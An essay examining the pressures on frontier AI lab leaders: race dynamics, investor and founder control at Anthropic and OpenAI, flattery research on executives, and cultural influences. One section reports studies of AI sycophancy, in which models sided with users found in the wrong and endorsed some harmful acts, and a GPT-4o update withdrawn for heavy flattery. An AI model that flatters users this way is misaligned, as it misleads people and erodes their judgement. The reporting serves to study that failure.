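Rivals can push a lab to hurry even when its investors are patient. In an example with invented numbers, two equally good labs, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 points. If they move at the same pace, they get 50 points each. If one speeds up while the other slows down, the faster lab gets 90 and the slower one 10. Each lab that speeds up also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both labs' totals by 30 points.

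| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 60 |
| **A speeds up** | A 60, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

If B slows down, A does better by speeding up, gaining 60 points instead of 50. If B speeds up, A still does better by speeding up, losing 10 points instead of 20. B reasons the same way, so both speed up and lose 10 points each, although both would have preferred to slow down together and gain 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

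The points can stand for anything a leader values. One leader may want the larger market share for the money and another because he thinks he would use the lead more safely than his rival, but the same table applies to both. In September 2026, Amodei called for limits on the whole industry without offering to stop alone, which is what one would expect a leader in this position to say. Mowshowitz also found a claim in Anthropic's filing that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. In June, even though Anthropic was ahead, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that its lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

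*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a fuller model in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and letting them know how far along everyone is can also raise the risk.

However, the dilemma depends on what the leaders believe. In the table, a lab that speeds up always gains 40 points of market and loses 30 points to the added danger. If each lab's speeding up took 45 points from both labs instead, each would do better to slow down whatever the other did. A leader therefore faces the dilemma only if he thinks his own company adds a moderate amount of danger, so his private judgement, including any bias in it, still matters.

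Outsiders can also change the result. A regulator who fined each lab 15 points for speeding up would make slowing down the better choice for both. The labs might cooperate without a regulator if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, and speeds up for good once the other has cheated. A lab that cheats then gains 10 points now but loses 60 in every later round, so cooperation can last if each lab thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance of another round after each one. Cooperation fails if cheating is hard to spot, or if a lab thinks speeding up once will win the race for good. Leaders who expect AI to start improving itself soon have some reason to think it will.

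Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can make cooperation more likely, for example by building trust and sharing the gains of success. Leaders who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore still work to get everyone out of it.

### What the funders can and cannot require

After the offering, and before a small dilution, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that exchanging them all would bring its stake to 23.8%. A contract limits Google to 15%. The two companies' shares carry no general votes, so neither can elect a director or force a product release. The shares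 gain votes if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but they would then join a class whose holders together have only 49.9% of the vote.

The funders have more leverage through future money and computing power. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $13 billion by June 2026 and could put in up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. The remaining $10 billion that Google has promised is conditional. Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, so one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers would gain customers if Anthropic stumbled.

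Some of this financing rewards speed directly. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. It bought half of that at the offering, and the rest still depends on the milestones. Other contracts give suppliers rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

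A commenter on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than Anthropic's staff or its trust, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. The reply seems right for both investors and cloud suppliers, since Amazon earns money from Anthropic's cloud spending whether or not it has a vote.

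Microsoft is in a similar position at OpenAI. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business and could use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's directors.

When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in the spring of 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it said the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October. It already had its own reasons to restructure, but SoftBank's condition is much better evidence of pressure than the size of anyone's stake, because it made as much as $20 billion depend on a specific change by a set date.

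In a July 2025 memo obtained by *Wired*, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had turned down Saudi money the year before, reportedly on national security grounds, and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI. But he thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He admitted that the deals would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

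Amodei wanted these investors to have a purely financial stake, and he still opposed building the largest data centres in the Gulf, where governments could gain control over them. He worried that the hope of further investment would still give the funders "soft power". He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions, and to refuse if the investors asked for them. By June 2026, according to Nolan, the company's backers included sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

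The memo is good evidence that Amodei felt constrained, since he was admitting to his own staff that the decision had a moral downside. It is weaker evidence that he had no alternative. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in a round led by American investors, with Qatar's fund as one of many participants, so it might have managed without Gulf money for some time.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

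Anthropic's founders designed their company to resist this kind of pressure. A trust elects most of its board, and the trust's five trustees are tasked with balancing the public's interests against those of the stockholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The original design let the trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors through a single Class T share.

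The trustees include Ben Bernanke, who once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

The founders' joint company holds a single Class F share, which gives them their majority of the general vote. That majority lets them elect the other three directors, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg reported that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

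The founders can outvote all the investors on most shareholder questions, and the trust's four directors can outvote the other three on the board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would probably have to persuade their directors or replace them.

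The trust is also limited in ways that its number of board seats doesn't show. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors on each side, and the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement isn't public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* shows that the trustees must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei before they appoint a new trustee. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

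Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors held what Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch" over the arrangement. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees now hold that power, the change would protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders. The company would still face pressure to grow, however, because many employees own stock and might not side with trustees who wanted to slow down.

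### What happened when OpenAI's board said no

OpenAI's safeguards were seriously tested on 17 November 2023, when its nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The directors had the legal right to fire him, and no investor could vote them out. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

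The causes of Altman's firing are still in dispute. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later accused him of withholding information and misrepresenting what was happening at the company. Independent reviewers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. After the review, Altman said he should have handled his disagreement with one board member with more grace and care. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

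The episode does show that the right to dismiss a chief executive can give a board little control when the staff can move to a company with plenty of computing power. If the directors had held out, much of the same work might have continued at Microsoft. That supports the structural view, but the episode also counts against the idea that leaders are interchangeable, because the staff and investors wanted Altman rather than a replacement who would face the same incentives.

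OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after two state attorneys general had examined its plans. In May, it had dropped a proposal to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The final deal replaced limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares, which made the company easier to fund. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

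Stokel-Walker reports, though, that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but said of those directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. Fortune quoted one critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement should its structure get in the way of a share sale.

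### How competition selects the leaders

The structural view can explain the leaders' conduct even if pressure never changed anyone's mind. People who think nobody should build advanced AI don't found frontier labs. Investors choose which founders to fund, and people who find the pace intolerable tend to resign. Over time the industry could fill with leaders who sincerely believe in moving fast.

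Two rounds of funding can turn a minority view among founders into the majority view. Suppose that 100 people want to start labs, of whom 30 favour speed and 70 favour caution. In each round, investors back half of the fast founders and a tenth of the cautious ones. On average, 7.5 fast founders and 0.7 cautious ones remain, so more than 90% of the remaining founders favour speed. Asking them whether they are sincere would not reveal the investors' selection, because all of them are sincere. Their agreement would also be poor evidence that they are right.

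Nobody knows how strong the real filter is, because the usual list has only five labs and the founders who never got funded left few records. Investors don't always insist on speed. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and raised billions of dollars for Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Defenders of the selection argument can answer that his company has not joined the leading labs. Nolan attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with businesses to its focus on safety, so moderate caution may help a lab commercially, and caution may hurt a lab only when it causes the lab to lose its lead.

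### How much freedom the founders have

Critics of the structural view reply that several of these leaders have far more freedom than an ordinary chief executive. Anthropic prepared its founder shares to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of ordinary shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote. Musk has even firmer control of SpaceX.

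Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality shows how much such control allows. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to limit that spending to $5 billion a year. Meta's virtual reality division had an operating loss of $13.7 billion that year and $16.1 billion the next. Zuckerberg did not ignore investors entirely, since he cut thousands of jobs elsewhere in the company, but he kept spending on the project he believed in. A founder who can sustain losses that large could also delay a model for safety reasons.

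Hassabis has had less freedom to act on his own. DeepMind's leaders sold the company to Google in 2014, then spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis could argue or resign, but he had no controlling vote.

Voting control protects a leader from shareholders but doesn't stop customers or researchers from leaving for a rival. Still, the leaders helped create the rivalry they now describe as a constraint. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google's lead, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each new lab gave the others another reason to hurry. Leaders who say competition leaves them no choice may be right about this year's decision while omitting their own earlier decisions that led to it.

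Leaders who say they have little choice are more believable when they try to loosen the constraint, for example by supporting enforceable limits on their own companies or avoiding contracts that only rapid growth can pay for. Amodei's call for industry-wide limits fits his account of the problem but requires little of Anthropic until its rivals agree. Meanwhile, Anthropic has signed some of the world's largest computing contracts. With its present cash and the founders' votes, it could hold back a model for a few months without any investor's permission. It might lose ground to OpenAI and Google, but its leaders would have to decide for themselves whether the delay was worth that risk.

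## The case that praise and status bend their judgement

A founder with firm voting control can overrule the shareholders, so the company depends heavily on that founder's judgement. Critics who blame flattery think admiration has damaged that judgement. They argue that a leader can be honest, uninterested in money and free of outside pressure, and still judge badly because too many people have told him he is right.

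### From status to stubbornness

A well-connected chief executive can recommend colleagues for board seats or better jobs, so they praise the chief executive's decisions and claim to agree more than they do. The chief executive treats this flattery as evidence of good judgement and becomes more confident than the record justifies. When results are poor, the chief executive blames the market or the staff who carried out the plan, rather than changing it.

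Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, interviewed a manager who had recently praised a chief executive for leading his company well through a rough patch. Industry conditions were improving at the same time and might have explained the recovery, "but I didn't mention that", the manager said.

Even experienced executives may fail to see through flattery. Earlier research that Park and colleagues review found that people readily spot flattery aimed at others but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. A compliment also prompts them to search their memory for past successes that confirm it, much as Kunda described. Hearing the same compliment from several people makes it more convincing, though often it shouldn't, because colleagues who would praise a plan whatever they thought of it provide no evidence about its quality.

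### What 451 chief executives reported

In January 2001 Park and colleagues sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. The researchers dropped those who left within three years and those for whom too few outside directors replied, leaving 451. They also surveyed people who might have flattered these executives, mostly directors and senior managers from other companies, and 3,135 replied.

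The researchers asked this second group how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight into strategy, and the average was 3.6 times. They had also claimed to share the chief executive's opinions when they didn't fully share them, 3.3 times on average. The researchers had approached about 13 such people for every chief executive who replied, so a typical chief executive would have received nearly fifty exaggerated compliments a year. The chief executives' own counts of the compliments they received closely matched what the others reported giving.

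To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked the chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, then subtracted the other group's ratings of them. They measured how much each company's strategy changed over the next two years by looking at its debt, range of markets, and spending on things like advertising, research and plant.

Chief executives with prestigious board seats, degrees and club memberships received more flattery, especially from people of lower standing. The more flattery they received, the more they overrated themselves. When their companies were doing worse than competitors, the overconfident ones changed strategy less, and the companies that changed less continued to do worse. At poorly performing companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery (standard deviation measures how widely a group varies) eventually raised the risk of dismissal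 by 64%. That would turn a 10% chance of being fired into about 16%.

The flattered executives had received as much bad news about their companies as the others. Flattery therefore seems to have affected how they interpreted it, so better reporting to them might not have helped. Executives with favourable press coverage were also more reluctant to change strategy, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for flattery from colleagues. The researchers suggest that chief executives respect the opinions of other executives more than those of journalists.

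In Boyer's *Warning to CEOs*, Stern advises executives to seek out candid people who don't depend on them for a job. But most of the potential flatterers in the study worked at other companies. An outside director who hopes for a recommendation also has a reason to flatter, so executives would do better to consider what an adviser wants from them than who employs the adviser.

### How much weight the survey can bear

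The researchers measured flattery and overconfidence in the same survey, so they could not observe which came first. A boss who is already overconfident may punish disagreement and so hear more false agreement. The pattern held when they adjusted for narcissism, and when they adjusted for earlier overconfidence among the 313 executives for whom they had that data. These checks make it less likely that overconfidence led to the flattery, but only an experiment could rule that out.

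The link between flattery and overconfidence is also modest. The correlation before any adjustment was 0.24, so differences in flattery accounted for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. A critic who knows only that a leader receives a lot of praise can't infer much about that leader's judgement.

An inflated ego does not always make a leader stubborn. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick found in 2007 that narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more than others did, and argued that a need for approval and attention drove the changes. Critics could blame vanity both for a leader who never changes course and for one who constantly does, so to make the theory testable they would have to say beforehand which they expect.

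Experiments once seemed to show a more direct effect, that power itself makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall either having power over someone or being powerless, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power were much more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. Charles Ebersole and colleagues retested the effect of power on perspective-taking in *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project with more than 3,000 participants, and found almost no sign of it. The claim that power blinds leaders to other people's views therefore needs better evidence than these experiments.

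*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports thirteen studies, with 4,612 participants in total, on how observers judge leaders who are flattered. Observers who see a leader do a flatterer a favour tend to conclude that the flattery fooled the leader, whether or not the leader has noticed the flatterer's motive. They then consider the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. People who watch AI leaders accept praise from politicians and investors may draw the same conclusion, so their impression that praise has fooled a leader is weak evidence that it has.

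### Agreement from a machine

AI companies' own models may also flatter their leaders. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured it in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers.

The researchers gave the models 11,587 prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, they approved of the user's conduct 48% more than people did.

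Cheng and colleagues summarise this as the models affirming users 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase, because the human rate in the Reddit cases was zero. If it is the average, the models approved in about 87% of the ordinary advice cases, compared with 39% for people.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to test how such agreement affects people. They randomly assigned each person to a response that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a dispute. In two experiments people imagined themselves in a dispute, and in the other they discussed a real one from their own lives with a model. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

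| Experiment | People | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. People also trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants trusted the advice less if they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

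The experiments assigned people to receive agreement or criticism at random, so they can show cause and effect, which the survey of chief executives could not. They had no neutral condition, however, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to worsen as a conversation goes on, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But the models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have replaced, so the rates may have changed.

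Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary adults with personal quarrels, not executives. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described showing more than 300 managers and executives Nvidia's recent share price and asking them to forecast it a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to colleagues. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. ChatGPT may have swayed them by sounding authoritative rather than by agreeing with them, so the experiment is evidence that a chatbot can make executives overconfident, but not that flattery was the reason.

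The leaders of AI companies know about sycophancy, and in 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o had been "overly flattering or agreeable". Knowing about it may not protect them much, since the people who distrusted the AI's advice were no less affected by it.

### What colleagues say about Altman

The best-known account of how an AI leader responds to praise and approval is an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. They interviewed more than a hundred people, and Altman himself over a dozen times. An OpenAI board member told them that Altman had "a strong desire to please people, to be liked in any given interaction". According to extracts in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), the same person alleged that he cared very little about the consequences of deceiving people.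 A senior Microsoft executive accused him of misrepresenting agreements and going back on them.

Farrow and Marantz also described memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and some board members read them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. Sutskever and Amodei both went on to run competing companies, though they raised their concerns before leaving OpenAI. The NonZero Newsletter pointed out that much of the other testimony is anonymous. Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* notes that the investigation produced no single "smoking gun" and that other insiders strongly defended Altman's leadership.

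Altman responded to the New Yorker article, which he called "incendiary", on his blog on 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he regretted being "conflict-averse", which he said had badly hurt him and the company. He also said he had handled himself badly in his conflict with the board that briefly removed him in 2023, and apologised to people he had hurt. Someone who avoids conflict may tell people what they want to hear without planning to deceive them, so his explanation offers a less sinister motive for some of the same behaviour.

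The allegations describe Altman pleasing other people. The flattery theory claims that other people's praise distorts his decisions, and the allegations wouldn't show that even if they were all true. Someone who wants to be liked might be especially easy to flatter, but that is a guess about Altman's character, and the investigation's evidence about what he told others does little to test it.

One disputed episode comes closer to the theory. Altman used to run Y Combinator, and Farrow and Marantz reported that its founder, Paul Graham, had told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied that he had meant something narrower: Altman had told him that all the firm's partners were happy, and when a partner later said that some were not, Graham concluded that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake,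 because no one running the firm wants to see that the partners are unhappy. If Altman was out of touch, the partners may have kept their complaints from him. They eventually took those complaints to Graham, and nothing in his account indicates that they had been flattering Altman.

### Courtship by governments and the press

Leaders of frontier labs receive public admiration. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London. Demis Hassabis received a knighthood and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. *Time*'s Person of the Year for 2025 was "the architects of AI", a group that included Altman, Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg. The magazine profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* describes a panel at which a monk named Kornfield warned Altman that he was about to embarrass him, then told the crowd, "He has a pure heart." Altman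 went on to tell the audience that people were right to be scared of AI.

Some of this praise may be deserved, and the leaders do much of the courting themselves. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast by Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, discusses how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders. A government that wants a data centre has a reason to praise him in return, and so does any host who wants a famous guest to come back.

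The survey of chief executives suggests that magazine covers matter less than praise from other executives. Leaders of frontier labs probably get less praise from one another than most chief executives do. Musk took Altman to court, and Huang accused AI chiefs of having a god complex. But investors, employees and business partners still have reasons to please these leaders. The staff revolt in Altman's favour in 2023 would have raised almost anyone's confidence, though many of the staff also had shares to sell.

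In the survey, flattery made the most difference when a company was doing badly and its chief executive had to decide whether to change course. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so quickly that their leaders have rarely faced that decision because of poor commercial results. Zuckerberg did, and kept spending on virtual reality through years of heavy losses, but a sincere belief in the technology would explain that as well as flattery would. If flattery did mislead him, Meta's board could not fire him to correct the error, whereas boards eventually fired some of the executives in the survey.

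Park and colleagues expect flattery to be most persuasive when a leader has no clear, objective measure of performance. Safety decisions bring slower feedback than sales do, so there is good reason to worry about how flattery affects these leaders' judgement of their models' safety. But this is an inference from evidence about other companies.

There is very little direct evidence that flattery changed a decision at any frontier lab. Musk's lawsuit exposed private messages and a journal, but the dispute was about money, control and honesty. To support the flattery theory, a document would have to show that colleagues praised a plan to the leader while doubting it among themselves, and that the leader then relied on their praise.

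The nearest documented case involves approval from customers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users who tried it beforehand had liked it, and OpenAI gave their reactions more weight. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days and later wrote that launching it had been the wrong call. This case differs from that of the flattered chief executives in the survey in two ways. The users had praised a product rather than the people deciding whether to release it, and OpenAI reversed itself quickly, while the chief executives tended to persist.

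## The case that their culture formed their aims

Money, competition and praise affect leaders who already have a company to run. Some observers think the earlier influences of upbringing, reading and friendships explain why these men wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first place. AGI usually means AI that can match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task. A little over a decade ago, the goal was unfashionable. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls that many people in the field laughed at Musk's early warnings about AI. So the founders' enthusiasm for AGI probably didn't come from mainstream computer science.

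### The people they knew

The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wanted to teach people to reason better and warned that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many decided that preventing such a disaster was among the best ways to do that. The two communities share members and funders.

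Altman has been frank about the rationalists' influence. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The praise was also a dig, because Yudkowsky wants the research stopped. The tweet is still unusually good evidence of influence, since the head of a lab named both a person and a decision that person affected.

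Amodei has ties to effective altruism. He was an early signatory of a pledge to give a tenth of his income to charity, and he once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

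Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism, and Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term. Critics doubt this. But the Amodeis' friends and funders show only that they had contact with the movement, and their beliefs could have led to that contact as easily as resulted from it. Dario Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence by 2013, and someone with that interest would have sought out the few people who shared it.

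### The books they read

The best-documented influence on Amodei is *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project. Amodei's identification with Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, is central to Kevin Roose's portrait of him in *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). VandeHei, summarising Roose, describes Amodei as believing that he is building the bomb and must finish before someone reckless does.

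Szilard's own experience is an awkward model for that plan. In 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a team in Paris published anyway. He pressed Franklin Roosevelt for an American bomb because he feared a German one, which never came close to completion. Although he had helped to start the American project, he had almost no say over how it ended. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it didn't reach President Truman before the bombing.

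Joseph Rotblat, another physicist on the project, drew a different conclusion from the same events. He had joined to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had stopped trying to build one. Someone who read Rhodes and identified with Rotblat might refuse to work at a frontier lab.

Rhodes is less worried about AI than Amodei, who has put the chance of it going "really, really badly" at 25%. Rhodes told The Information that new technologies always set off a moral panic, and that preachers in 17th-century Britain called coal the "devil's excrement". He thinks societies gradually add controls to each technology until it becomes manageable. He spoke to Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies of his book, so at least some of the staff have heard this view.

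The bomb also makes a good story for writers. The publisher's description of Roose's book on NetGalley (2026) calls the AI race "the twenty-first century's Manhattan Project", and that theme gives Roose a reason to emphasise Szilard. But Altman had already made the comparison in May 2015, when he emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Their exchange was a step towards OpenAI.

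Science fiction has left traces at most of the labs. Musk named xAI's chatbot, Grok, after a word from a Robert Heinlein novel, and SpaceX's landing ships have names from Iain M. Banks's novels about a civilisation run by benevolent machines. Zuckerberg took the name of his virtual reality project, the "metaverse", from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. In the same essay he criticises people who discuss AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, using language that sounds like religion or science fiction.

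These borrowings show what the leaders read and enjoyed, but they are weaker evidence of what the leaders wanted, since a person can choose a project for other reasons and then take its name from a novel. Zuckerberg's case is probably the strongest, because virtual reality's limited commercial success does little to explain his persistence.

### Altman's start-ups and Hassabis's laboratory

Altman left Stanford in 2005 to found a company in Y Combinator's first group of start-ups, and he ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. In a 2019 essay on how to succeed, he advised readers to focus on "adding another zero" to whatever they measured success by. The advice makes sense for an investor in start-ups. Someone who puts $100,000 into each of 100 companies can lose at most $10 million. If 99 of the investments become worthless and the other grows a thousandfold, the investor ends up with $100 million.

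VandeHei, following Roose, credits Altman with two gifts, selling and an unshakable belief that bigger models will keep getting better. That belief fits a habit of betting on scale. The habit could mislead someone building a technology he thinks might cause a catastrophe, because the losses would not be limited to the investor's stake. Altman has repeatedly said that AI could go very badly, so he knows that it differs from an ordinary start-up in this way. It is harder to tell whether he acts on that knowledge when a release date approaches.

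Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a teenage games designer who took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis and conversations with his collaborators and critics, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose's account, Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern a laboratory that would develop AI and show it to the public only after solving big problems. He also doubted that scaling up language models would work as well as Altman and Amodei believed.

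Hassabis's scientific training may plausibly explain both the hope and the doubt. Yet after ChatGPT's success, Google DeepMind built and released large language models at about the same pace as its rivals. If upbringing and training made Altman eager to scale and Hassabis reluctant, the difference affected when each man entered the race more than what he did afterward. Hassabis also had less freedom to act on his preferences because Google owned his company.

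### What the critics say about the culture

In *The Californian Ideology*, published in 1995, two decades before OpenAI was founded, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that Silicon Valley had fused "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". The two groups could live with their disagreement about capitalism because both believed in *technological determinism*, the idea that technology follows its own path and remakes society whatever people decide. The hippies expected computers to bring direct democracy, while the entrepreneurs expected a perfect market with little government. Barbrook and Cameron objected that the computer and the internet had depended on public money, beginning with a British government grant of £17,470 for Charles Babbage's calculating machine.

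Silicon Valley's boosters called this the work of "looney lefties", according to the publisher's summary of a later edition, *The Internet Revolution*. Some of it no longer describes AI leaders well, since several have asked governments for rules, but the point about determinism fits them better. In the email that proposed a Manhattan Project, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In a 2026 essay, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He took the title of his earlier, optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, from a 1967 poem about computers and nature living in harmony by Richard Brautigan, a San Francisco counterculture writer.

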